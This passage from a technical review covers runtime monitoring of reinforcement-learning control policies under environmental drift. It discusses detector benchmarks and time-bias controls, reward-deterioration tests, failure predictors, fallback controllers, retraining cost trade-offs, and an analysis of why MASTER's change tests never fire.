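| Severity | Movement per step, relative to normal | AUROC | Normal steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times | 0.608 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 times | 0.714 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 times | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 times | 0.882 | 29% |
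| 0.8 | 2.20 times | 0.927 | 17% |

The main result for this fault, 0.927, matches the highest severity, where the state changes more than twice as much per step as it should. An operator would want to detect a worn machine well before that. At a 15 per cent change, PEDM's scores barely separate faulty from normal flight. Small changes can still do harm, as in Danesh and Fern's test of a walking robot under slightly stronger gravity. OOD-RL-Bench does not measure the loss of reward at each severity, so it cannot show whether any of the changes PEDM misses are harmful.

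### The matched-time control

Researchers usually calculate the AUROC by comparing scores from steps after the fault with scores from steps before it in the same run. In LunarLander, early and late steps differ even without a fault, because the craft descends at first and is later near or on the ground. A detector that output only the step number would have an AUROC of 1.

To measure this bias, Mittag and colleagues took normal flights and labelled everything from step 166 onwards as abnormal. An unbiased detector should then score about 0.5. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812, and five other detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density scored 0.376 because its scores tend to fall later in a flight, so the usual comparison would make it look worse than it is.

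The matched-time control removes the bias by changing what the detector has to distinguish:

1. For each faulty flight, the researchers run a normal flight with the same random seed.
2. They discard the steps before the fault.
3. They compare the scores after the fault with the scores at the same steps of the normal flight.

Every step number now occurs equally often on both sides, so a detector that outputs the step number scores exactly 0.5. The average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 under the usual method to 0.539 with this control, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

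*OOD-RL-Bench* also offers a simpler correction: subtracting the bias measured on normal flights from the ordinary AUROC. This would lower PEDM's AUROC to below 0.80. This subtraction probably corrects too much, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the bias can add little to a good detector's score. Directly comparing matched steps avoids this problem.

Similar effects have distorted other tests. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that anomalies in a widely used Yahoo collection tend to occur near the end of a recording, so an algorithm that always labels the last point as abnormal would often be right. In robot tests, failed runs commonly last until the time limit. On one set of tasks, Jadhav and colleagues identified every failure from the elapsed time alone, with false alarms in about 10 per cent of successful runs. When they compared runs only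 up to an equal length, the AUROC of elapsed time was 0.500. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied a similar control to a monitor that counts the time since the robot last moved appreciably, and its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

The control does not separate the fault from its consequences. After a live fault, the two flights follow different paths, and one may crash while the other lands. A detector can get a high AUROC from the many steps after the craft is already in trouble. An operator also has no fault-free copy of a real machine to compare it with, so the control can help choose a detector but cannot run as part of one.

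### What one simulated lander cannot settle

The ranking of the detectors may not hold for other tasks. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared PEDM with a detector that uses two statistics for each sensor: the average of the last ten readings, and how closely the latest reading resembles the others. On Pusher, the simple detector had the higher AUROC in nine of ten tests. For severe changes on Reacher, PEDM was far better in four of the five tests, and the simple detector scored only between 0.65 and 0.72. Across the two tasks, PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.99.

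OOD-RL-Bench also used only one trained policy, so its 20 flights per fault measure variation between flights but not between policies. Another policy might land just as well but fire the main engine less often, which would make a fault in that engine harder to detect. Every fault begins at the same step, so the results also do not show whether a fault is easier to detect early in the descent or close to the ground.

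The researchers injected every fault themselves, so they knew when it began and what it changed. A worn machine may develop several small faults at once, with no clear starting point for measuring detection delay.

The benchmark also does not measure whether an alarm came before any harm. It counts each alarm after step 166 as correct, even if the policy could have landed safely despite the fault or the craft had already crashed. For the stuck engine, the average delay was 45 steps, and an alarm that late is useful only if the craft can still recover.

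Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this directly for robot arms. They saved the complete state of the simulator at regular intervals and restarted failed runs from each saved state to find the last moment at which the robot still had a good chance of success. For one policy, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained any such moment if the robot simply continued. The number rose to 34 with a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and drew back.

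When the robot simply continued, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable moment, counting only failures that had both an alarm and such a moment. Slow detection only partly explains this. The chance to recover often ended early, so for the policy with 66 failures, an alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable cases. Researchers could run the same test in LunarLander by saving the state at each alarm, switching to a fallback controller, and counting safe landings.

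## Simulation experiments: monitors that watch rewards or predict failures

A transition error shows that the system responds differently to the agent's actions, but not whether the difference is harmful. A monitor can instead test whether the agent's reward has fallen, or estimate how likely the current run is to end in an accident. However, the reward may fall only slowly, and a predictor trained before the drift may no longer be accurate.

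### Weighting the rewards

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test to detect when a fixed agent's rewards start to fall. The usual approach compares the average reward over whole episodes, which are complete runs of the task. This weights every step equally, although rewards at some steps vary far more than at others even when nothing is wrong. In Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a rod pointing upwards, the variance at some steps is up to 100,000 times that at others. Rewards within an episode are also correlated, for hundreds of steps in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

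The test uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of the reward at each step and the covariance of each pair of steps. Engineers estimate it from recorded normal episodes. Each step's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse matrix, and the score is the weighted sum of the rewards:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad s = \sum_t w_t r_t.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

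For example, suppose an episode has two steps, each with a normal average reward of 10. The rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 0.5, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{3.75}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums are 3.5/3.75 and 0.5/3.75, so the steady first step counts seven times as much as the noisy second one. Suppose drift lowers both rewards by 1.

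| | Plain total, $r_1 + r_2$ | Weighted total, $7r_1 + r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal average | 20 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Average after drift | 18 | 72 |
| Drop, in standard deviations | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| Chance of detection from ten episodes | 83% | 95% |

The last row assumes normally distributed rewards and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The plain total would need 1.6 times as many episodes to match the weighted total.

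Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards are normally distributed and the drift lowers all of them equally, no test with the same false-alarm probability detects the drift more often than a test on the weighted total of the rewards. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the weighted total still works at least as well as the plain total when there are many episodes.

The weights can mislead when drift affects some steps differently from others. Suppose drift raises the first reward in the example by 0.5 and lowers the second by 2. The plain total falls by 1.5, but the weighted total rises by 1.5, so the harm makes an alarm less likely. Greenberg and Mannor saw this problem when they lengthened the rod in Pendulum. One of their variants adds up only the worst 90 per cent of the steps, which helps in some cases. Another, which runs that variant alongside standard tests, was the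 only one to handle every change they tried.

Shortening the rod raised the average reward but lowered some heavily weighted rewards, and the test raised alarms. The researchers regard these alarms as a useful early warning. But the drift was benign at that point, since the total reward had improved, so even a reward monitor can raise alarms about harmless changes.

### Setting the threshold from whole episodes

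To limit false alarms over repeated tests, Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by bootstrap, which means resampling recorded data to imitate new data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the normal records and join them into an artificial run.
2. Apply the test at every point where the real monitor would apply it, and keep the most extreme result.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose the threshold that only 5 per cent of the artificial runs would cross.

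Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. The procedure also allows for several tests running in parallel. In Pendulum, for instance, the monitor tested the last three episodes and the last 30. It ran these tests 20 times per episode, so it could raise an alarm before an episode ended.

The resulting false-alarm rate in Pendulum was 5 per cent per 30 episodes, or roughly one false alarm in 585 episodes (117,000 steps). Unlike the e-process described earlier, this procedure limits the chance of a false alarm only over a run of a chosen length.

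The procedure requires episodes that are independent of each other, and enough normal ones. Greenberg and Mannor used between 3,000 and 10,000 per task, although 300 were enough to control false alarms in HalfCheetah. If each day at a cooling plant were an episode, 300 would take about ten months to collect, and consecutive days would not be independent because they have similar weather. In his summary of the work, Greenberg suggests using normal data from the test period before a product goes on sale.

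The normal data could also come from the simulator. A single test on the first real episodes would then show whether the sim-to-real gap is harmful, meaning that the policy earns less than in simulation. Greenberg and Mannor mention this use, but all their experiments compare one simulation with another.

### How quickly the reward test detected changes

They trained one agent each for Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid (a two-legged robot that has to walk without falling). They then changed the tasks and monitored the fixed agents in 100 runs for each change. Some changes altered the dynamics, such as the length of the Pendulum rod, the mass of the HalfCheetah robot, gravity, or the size of the Humanoid robot's legs. Others increased the penalty for using the motors, which is subtracted from the reward at each step. The comparison tests were the average reward, a version of CUSUM, and Hotelling's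 test, which checks for a shift of the averages in any direction.

The false-alarm rates stayed close to the intended 5 per cent. The new tests detected higher motor costs in every run on all three tasks, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests often missed them. In Pendulum, the average reward did not reveal the change even when the motor cost tripled. The new tests also detected random noise in Pendulum's actions in every run. In HalfCheetah, a window of five episodes was enough to detect a 30 per cent rise in motor cost quickly, but detecting a 10 per cent rise required a window of 50.

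The standard tests sometimes did worse with more data. For some changes in HalfCheetah, they detected the change more often from the first 100 steps than from ten complete episodes of 1,000 steps each. The later rewards are noisier, and the tests give them too much weight.

These results are weaker evidence about drift. A higher motor cost changes the reward but leaves the dynamics and the agent's behaviour unchanged, so a transition monitor would have nothing to detect. It also tends to lower the rewards fairly evenly, which suits the test. Results for changed dynamics, such as the longer rod, were more mixed. The CUSUM in this comparison, like the one in OOD-RL-Bench, did not use the true likelihood ratios, so it was not the optimal version.

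A delay of a few episodes means several hundred steps in Pendulum and several thousand in HalfCheetah. The transition monitor PEDM with CUSUM detected severe changes in CartPole in about three steps. The tasks and changes differ too much for a direct comparison, but a reward test would rarely be fast enough to stop a robot before it falls.

### Predicting accidents from value estimates

Zolfagharian and colleagues developed SMARLA, a monitor that predicts whether the current episode will end in a safety violation. It learns from safe and unsafe test episodes of the trained agent. Its only input is the agent's Q-values for the available actions.

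SMARLA first groups states with similar Q-values. It divides each Q-value by a bucket width $d$ and rounds up, and two states belong to the same group if the results match for every action. For example, with two actions and $d = 0.5$, a state with Q-values of 4.3 and 4.6 gives (9, 10). A state with 4.1 and 4.9 gives the same pair, so it belongs to the same group, while a state with 3.9 and 4.6 gives (8, 10) and belongs to a different one. In Cart-Pole, this reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups.

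The monitor represents an episode as a list of ones and zeros that records which groups the agent has visited so far, but not in what order. A random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on random samples of the data, then estimates the probability of a violation by averaging the trees' individual estimates.

The spread of the trees' estimates gives a confidence interval. If $\bar{p}$ is their average, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $m$ the number of trees, the 95 per cent interval is

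$$\bar{p} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of this interval reaches 0.5. With 100 trees, an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the upper end is 0.53, so SMARLA raises an alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried applying the threshold to the average and to the lower end of the interval, which generally gave later alarms but fewer false ones.

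This interval is better understood as an adjustable margin around the threshold, not as the uncertainty about the accident. With 400 trees and the same average and spread, the upper end would drop to 0.49 and the alarm would disappear, even though the monitor would have no new information about the agent.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes of each of three simulated tasks. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car must build up speed between two hills. In the highway task, a car drives among other vehicles. The table gives the results for alarms based on the upper end of the interval.

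| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violation | cart goes too far from the centre | car crosses the left border | collision |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| Safe episodes with a false alarm | 1% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Average lead time (steps) | 104.5 | 74.2 | 3.1 |
| Shortest lead time (steps) | 67 | 57 | 1 |

Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation. It is long in the first two tasks partly because they are predictable. Neither has random disturbances in its standard form, and the agent always takes the same action in the same state, so the starting position determines the whole episode. Lead time would be shorter on a real machine with random disturbances.

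In highway driving, the more demanding test, SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions and raised false alarms in 46 safe episodes, so roughly half of its alarms were false. When Zolfagharian and colleagues had the monitor count how often the agent had visited each group, its predictions late in the episode improved, but false alarms rose to 67.

After an alarm, they also let every episode finish so they could record the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that the alarms came before the violations, but not that braking or another response at that moment would have prevented them.

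### Old value estimates under new dynamics

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained and tested SMARLA on episodes from the same agent in the same simulated tasks, so they did not test it under changed dynamics. They assume that the Q-value patterns that preceded violations in testing will recur in operation.

Drift can break this assumption without showing in the Q-values. The agent's value network and policy are fixed, so a given state produces the same Q-values however much the dynamics have changed. In the earlier example of the robot beside the ledge, the short route costs 14.9 on average when the fall probability is 0.005 per step. If gravel raises that probability to 0.02, the true cost rises to 28.3, but the network still estimates 14.9. If the robot passes through the same positions as before, SMARLA receives the same groups and predicts the old accident rate of about 5 per cent per crossing,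 although the true rate is now 18 per cent.

SMARLA could still detect drift that pushes the agent into states from which it had accidents during testing. For example, a steady wind that drives the cart towards the edge of its track might produce the same warning signs as those accidents. The lead time could be much shorter, however, because the wind might carry the cart over the edge faster than in any training episode.

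Drift may also take the agent into groups that never occurred in the training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the run when this happened, but chose to ignore the new groups because there were few of them and the predictions remained accurate. After drift, new groups could be the best available evidence that conditions are unfamiliar, and SMARLA could check for this simply by counting them separately.

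Collecting enough accidents to train the predictor is also difficult. The training data contained between 215 and 279 unsafe episodes per task. If one run in 1,000 ended in an accident, 200 accidents would require about 200,000 runs. Engineers could collect that many runs only in a simulator, so the sim-to-real gap would affect the predictor too.

### Later failure predictors

More recent work on failure prediction mostly concerns robot arms and other machines whose policies are trained to imitate demonstrations. These methods address some of SMARLA's limitations, though they are not direct successors to it.

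*ReAP*, the 2026 paper on predicting robot failures, also learns from successful and failed runs. It adds a model that forecasts how a proposed action would change the camera image, and it estimates the risk of failure before the robot acts. SMARLA uses only the states the agent has already visited. Forecasting an action's effect can give an earlier warning, but the forecast again depends on the dynamics in the training data.

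Römer, Kobras and Worbis (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about its actions. They set both thresholds from a small number of successful runs. In five simulated and real environments, the monitor distinguished real failures from harmless unfamiliar situations better than existing methods. Because it requires both conditions, it misses failures under drift if the observations look normal or the policy is confident in an action that no longer works.

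*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a check for sudden inconsistencies in the robot's actions with a slower check on its progress through the task. Together, they allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than either check alone. Jadhav and colleagues instead update their predictor after each episode based on its outcome, which could help the predictor follow drift if someone can label the outcomes.

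### What the reward adds to transition monitoring

How much longer a reward monitor takes to detect the change depends on how noisy the reward is. Suppose the weak pump in the earlier cooling example raises a plant's daily energy use by 3 per cent, and daily use normally has a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The shift is 0.3 standard deviations, so each day provides $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$ nats of evidence. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, the average delay is about $6.9/0.045$, or 153 days, compared with 15 minutes for the transition monitor.

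Most of the daily variation comes from the weather and the number of people in the building. If engineers can predict energy use from these and reduce the unexplained variation to 2 per cent, the delay falls to about six days. Greenberg and Mannor weight the rewards for the same reason, to remove noise unrelated to the fault.

The reward also has to be measurable outside the simulator. An electricity meter records a plant's energy use, but if a robot is rewarded for speed in simulation, measuring that speed on the real robot may require external cameras.

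An operator should not wait for the reward to fall before acting on a transition alarm when the possible harm is sudden and irreversible. Running both monitors also creates more chances for false alarms, so engineers would have to tighten the thresholds. The bootstrap procedure can do this for several tests together.

### Handing control to a fallback controller

If a monitor detects danger in time, a simpler controller can take over from the learned policy. A common design is Simplex, which dates back to work by Lui Sha in 2001. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with three parts: the learned policy, a fallback controller that engineers have verified with a model of the system, and a rule for choosing between them.

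The rule uses a safety margin such as

$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s,$$

where the matrix $P$ comes from the analysis of the fallback controller. The margin is 1 at the centre of the safe region and 0 at its edge. As long as the dynamics match the model, the fallback controller keeps the system inside this region. The learned policy acts while the margin is above a chosen minimum, and the fallback controller acts whenever it is not.

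For example, suppose the state is a single position $x$, the safe region is $-1 < x < 1$, and the margin is $1 - x^2$. If the minimum allowed margin is 0.36, the fallback controller takes over when the system is 0.8 from the centre. The learned policy must move the system less than the remaining 0.2 in one step, or the system could leave the safe region before the switch.

Suppose also that the position changes according to $x' = 1.2x + u$, where $u$ is the command, so the system moves away from the centre unless the controller acts. The fallback command is $u = -0.3x$, which gives $x' = 0.9x$ and moves the system from 0.8 to 0.72 in one step. The margin is then 0.48, so control returns to the learned policy, which may immediately push the system back out. To prevent rapid switching, engineers can require a larger margin to return control than to take it away, for instance by waiting until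 the system is within 0.5 of the centre.

Drift can invalidate the fallback controller as well as the learned policy. If wear leaves the motor with 60 per cent of its strength, the fallback command has only 60 per cent of its effect. The position then follows $x' = 1.2x - 0.18x = 1.02x$ and moves slowly outwards. Starting from 0.8, the system leaves the safe region after 12 steps, even with the fallback controller in charge throughout. The original verification would have been correct only for the motor before it wore.

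In this example the fallback controller works until the motor has lost a third of its strength. A stronger command, $u = -0.9x$, would still return the worn system towards the centre. Engineers can therefore verify the fallback controller for a range of dynamics, though control will then be rougher or more cautious. A fallback that does not depend on the part likely to change is even safer. For example, cutting the power may be enough for a robot arm, though not for an aircraft.

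### Choosing a trigger: the video-streaming study

The margin in a Simplex design measures how close the system is to danger. A monitor can also trigger the switch when the learned policy faces unfamiliar conditions. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three such triggers for an agent that chooses the picture quality of streamed video.

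The agent, Pensieve, picks one of six quality levels for each video segment of about four seconds. Its reward increases with quality and decreases with pauses and abrupt changes in quality. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has already downloaded. Rotman and colleagues used two sets of recorded mobile-network speeds, from Norway and Belgium, and four artificial sets. Pensieve outperformed the rule in all six cases where it was trained and tested on the same set. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

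The three triggers were:

- **Novelty.** A classifier trained on normal data checks whether the recent network speeds look unfamiliar.
- **Value uncertainty.** Five networks estimate the value of the same policy, and the monitor measures how much they disagree.
- **Action uncertainty.** Five separately trained agents each propose an action, and the monitor measures how much the proposals differ.

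For a fair comparison, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks. All three sometimes switched unnecessarily, so they did slightly worse on these networks than Pensieve alone, but still better than the simple rule.

On unfamiliar networks, all three improved on Pensieve's average, median and worst results. Novelty gave the best average and the best worst case, while value uncertainty gave the highest single result. Action uncertainty was far less reliable and averaged worse than random choices.

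Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained agents can learn different but equally good policies. The agents then disagree even under familiar network conditions, so the threshold has to be high, and the monitor misses real problems. The value networks all assess one policy, so they are less likely to disagree. The difference between the other two triggers also makes sense, because novelty cautiously switches away from Pensieve whenever conditions look unfamiliar, while value uncertainty leaves Pensieve in control if the value networks agree that it will do well.

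The novelty trigger's success may not carry over to physical machines. The agent observes network speed, so a different network shows up directly in its data. A weak motor may leave every reading within its normal range, as in the CartPole tests where monitors that used only states detected little. Value networks trained on the old dynamics can also give the same wrong estimate. In the 2021 benchmark described earlier, disagreement between Q-value networks was a weak signal on the pendulum, even for large changes.

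The study also used networks that differed from the training data from the start of each session, so it measured how well each trigger chose between the two controllers, but not how quickly it would respond to a network that changed during a video.

### Blending the two controllers

Cao, Zhao and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Their system, AutoSafe, carries out a mixture of the learned action and the safe action,

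$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}},$$

where the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. If $m$ is the safety margin, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

The agent learns $p$, which controls how late the safe action begins to dominate. Halfway to the boundary, the safe action has a weight of 38 per cent if $p = 1$ but only 8 per cent if $p = 5$.

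In a comparison on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each, AutoSafe had no safety violations. A Simplex design had none on the two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and regulating blood glucose, and almost none with a four-legged robot. With a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, Simplex averaged 50 violations per training run and a return of 17.5, while AutoSafe averaged a return of 740.8. Simplex had the better return on glucose regulation.

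Much of AutoSafe's advantage comes from learning during operation, so it may not apply to a fixed policy. When Simplex replaces an action, the agent learns little about how to improve the action it proposed. AutoSafe's blended action still depends partly on the agent's proposal, so the agent can learn more from the result. A fixed policy does not use that information, but it could still benefit from a smoother change of control, which strains a machine less than a sudden one.

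Blending can also create a dangerous action from two safe ones. If the learned policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback controller would pass it on the right, averaging their actions leads straight into the obstacle. AutoSafe gives the fallback controller full control at the boundary, but its guarantee there depends on the same dynamics model as Simplex's guarantee. Cao, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that changing environments may require the safety design to adapt.

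### Handing control back after a drift alarm

In a Simplex design, the learned policy can resume once the system is well inside the safe region. After a drift alarm, being in the safe region is not enough. A robot with a weak motor may be standing safely in the middle of a room, but it would still not respond to the learned policy's commands as the simulated robot did in training.

Rewards cannot show whether conditions are normal while the fallback controller is in charge, because the records of normal rewards come from the learned policy, and a cautious controller may earn less even in normal conditions. SMARLA has a similar problem, since its predictions are based on the learned policy choosing the remaining actions.

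A transition monitor can keep running under the fallback controller if its dynamics model has learned how the system responds to that controller's actions. If the model has only data from the learned policy, the new actions may themselves cause large prediction errors, and the alarm may never stop. Engineers should therefore record normal runs under both controllers before deployment. Even then, as at the ledge, the monitor can miss a recovery if the fallback controller never uses the commands that revealed the fault, such as opening a valve fully. Before returning control to the learned policy, the operator would have to test those commands where a failure does no damage.

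## Retraining after an alarm: theory and simulation experiments

A fallback controller limits the damage after an alarm, but it usually earns less reward than the learned policy did before the drift. If the change is lasting, the operator may want a new policy. Retraining costs money, takes time and can produce a policy worse than the old one, so an alarm alone does not justify it.

### When retraining pays

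Retraining pays when the loss it would recover before the next change exceeds its cost and risk:

$$\ell\,(D - d) > C + pH.$$

Here $\ell$ is the daily loss that a new policy would recover, $D$ is the number of days until the next change, and $d$ is the number of days retraining takes. $C$ is the cost of retraining, $p$ is the chance that the new policy fails, and $H$ is the harm if it does.

Suppose the weak pump from the earlier cooling example raises a plant's energy bill of £1,500 a day by 3 per cent, or £45. A policy retrained for the weak pump would save £30 of this a day, and only a repair could recover the other £15. Retraining takes 14 days and costs £1,500 in engineers' time. The new policy also has a 5 per cent chance of doing £6,000 of damage, which adds £300 to the expected cost.

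If the next change comes after 90 days, the new policy runs for 76 days and saves £2,280, more than the £1,800 that retraining costs. If the change comes after 60 days, the policy saves only £1,380. Retraining breaks even when the change comes after 74 days.

The possibility of a false alarm can reverse the decision to retrain. With a 30 per cent chance that the pump is fine, the expected saving over 90 days falls to £1,596, and immediate retraining loses £204 on average. If a £100 inspection can determine whether the pump is weak, inspecting first and retraining only if it is weak gives an expected gain of £236. The operator may also find that a repair is cheaper than a new policy.

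The operator rarely knows when the next change will come, though a calendar gives the date of a seasonal change and maintenance records give the average time between faults.

The formula also assumes that the old policy is safe enough to keep running. If it is not, the alternative to retraining is the fallback controller, and $\ell$ is the daily saving compared with that controller. Some safety problems, like the one at the ledge, need a change in the costs or constraints before retraining.

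### Choosing a trigger

Engineers can retrain on a fixed schedule, after a fall in reward, or after a drift alarm. To compare the three, suppose harmful changes occur at random, once every 180 days on average. Each adds £30 a day to the recoverable loss until the next retraining, and every retraining costs £1,800 including the risk. On a schedule of one retraining every $\tau$ days, a change goes uncorrected for $\tau/2$ days on average, so the total cost per day is

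$$\frac{1800}{\tau} + \frac{30}{180}\cdot\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

This is lowest at about 147 days. The table compares that schedule with drift alarms and with the reward monitors from the previous section, which use either raw energy records or records corrected for weather and occupancy. It leaves out the 14 days of retraining, which add the same amount in every case.

| Trigger | Average wait | Unnecessary retraining | Cost per day |
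|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, every 147 days | 73 days | about four in ten | £24 |
| Raw reward | 153 days | one per 1,000 days | £37 |
| Corrected reward | 6 days | one per 1,000 days | £13 |
| Drift alarm | under a day | none | £10 |
| Drift alarm | under a day | one per harmful change | £20 |
| Drift alarm | under a day | two per harmful change | £30 |

A drift alarm is the cheapest trigger for retraining if it rarely responds to benign changes, but it costs more than retraining on a schedule if two in three retrainings are unnecessary. This supports the earlier suggestion to check the reward records after an alarm before changing the policy.

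Few experiments directly compare scheduled retraining with drift-triggered retraining. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared the two for a model that predicts loan defaults, which is a supervised learning task with no agent. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining. Retraining every year from 2010 to 2018 cost 45 units and gave an average AUROC of 0.661, against 0.608 with no updates. A drift-triggered rule cost 12 units and gave 0.641, or about 60 per cent of the improvement for roughly a quarter of the cost. However, they chose the rule's thresholds using data from the same nine years, which an operator could not do, and tested only one dataset.

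### Dynamic regret

Theoretical work on learning in changing environments usually leaves out the cost of retraining and measures only the lost reward. Its standard measure is dynamic regret, the difference between what the best policy for each episode would have earned and what the agent earned:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_t^{*}(s_t) - V_t^{\pi_t}(s_t)\big].$$

$V_t^{*}(s_t)$ is the highest expected return from the starting state $s_t$ under the dynamics of episode $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent used in that episode.

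At the ledge, the short route is the best one before the gravel arrives, so a robot that takes it has no regret. Once the fall probability reaches 0.02, each further crossing by the short route adds 8.3 to the regret, or 8,300 after 1,000 crossings. The regret of a fixed policy that is no longer the best grows in proportion to time. If an agent keeps adapting, its regret should grow more slowly than time, so that its average loss per episode shrinks.

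If the environment goes through $L$ stable periods in $T$ rounds, the lowest achievable regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{LT}$. For ten periods and a million rounds, this is about 3,200, or 0.3 per cent of the maximum total reward if each round's reward is between 0 and 1. This figure leaves out constant factors and logarithms, which matter a great deal.

### MASTER

Most earlier methods needed to know in advance how often or how much the environment would change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed an algorithm called MASTER that does not. It is a wrapper around an ordinary learning algorithm designed for a stable environment, and works as follows:

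1. It takes a block of $2^n$ rounds and divides it into intervals of every length from 1 to $2^n$, doubling each time.
2. It schedules copies of the learning algorithm on randomly chosen intervals, plus one copy for the whole block.
3. In each round, it follows and updates the copy with the shortest interval, and pauses the others.
4. It runs two tests for a change. If either gives an alarm, it discards everything and starts again.

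In a typical case, an interval of $2^m$ rounds within a block of $2^n$ rounds gets a copy with probability $\sqrt{2^m/2^n}$. A block of 1,024 rounds contains 256 four-round intervals, each with a 1 in 16 chance of getting a copy, so about 16 of these short copies interrupt the long one.

The short copies start learning from scratch, so they try actions that the long copy no longer takes. They can therefore discover improvements that a fixed policy would miss, such as the new railing at the ledge.

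The tests use the learning algorithm's optimistic estimate of the best attainable reward. The test for improvements checks whether a finished copy earned far more than the lowest estimate in the block. The test for losses checks whether rewards since the start of the block have been far below the estimates.

MASTER requires an agent that keeps learning on the real system, so it can't monitor a fixed policy. The agent is untrained after each restart, so on a robot or a cooling plant, engineers would have to correct a simulator first and then restart the agent inside it.

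### Why MASTER's tests do not fire

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated how large a change the tests need. To avoid false alarms, the test for losses requires the average shortfall to reach at least

$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\ln T}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

For a run of 100,000 rounds, this threshold is 11.5. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1 and the test cannot give an alarm. The threshold of the test for improvements is three times as high.

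According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, the detection scheme needs at least 1.24 billion rounds to work, which would take more than 2,000 years at one episode a minute. The minimum is higher for particular problems. In a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and several options ("arms") of unknown average reward, it is 143 billion even with two arms. The 1.24 billion figure comes from the test for improvements. By the same arithmetic, the test for losses could give an alarm in a run of about 80 million rounds, but only if every quantity took its most favourable value.

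The regret bound has the same weakness. With its constants and logarithms written out, it is at least

$$24\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T\,\sqrt{T}\,(1 + 15\ln T).$$

For a million rounds, the regret bound is about 1.4 billion, although even an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of at most a million. The bound is not informative until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{14}$.

Wei and Luo's paper contained no experiments, so Gerogiannis and colleagues ran MASTER on five-armed bandits for up to 100,000 steps, averaging over 4,000 runs. They compared it with methods that restart when a change detector raises an alarm. One of these, GLR-klUCB, uses a version of the generalised likelihood ratio test described earlier. In the table, "large" changes shift some arms' average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4, while "small" changes make the worst arm the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05.

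| Actual changes, evenly spaced | Declared by MASTER | Declared by GLR-klUCB, large changes | Declared by GLR-klUCB, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |

MASTER declared no changes in any setting and performed about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random on 5 per cent of steps. The detector-based methods consistently had lower regret, even though GLR-klUCB missed most of the small changes. In nearly every case with large changes, they also beat random restarts whose rate was set from the true frequency of changes. These results are for problems with one state, where an agent can relearn everything in a few hundred steps, whereas a robot would take far longer to relearn after a restart.

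### Later methods for restarting

In a second paper, *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report an error in the proof behind MASTER. The proof assumes that a certain event has occurred, which changes the probabilities of the random scheduling decisions, but still uses the original probabilities. They believe the error cannot be repaired, in which case MASTER's regret bound is unproven.

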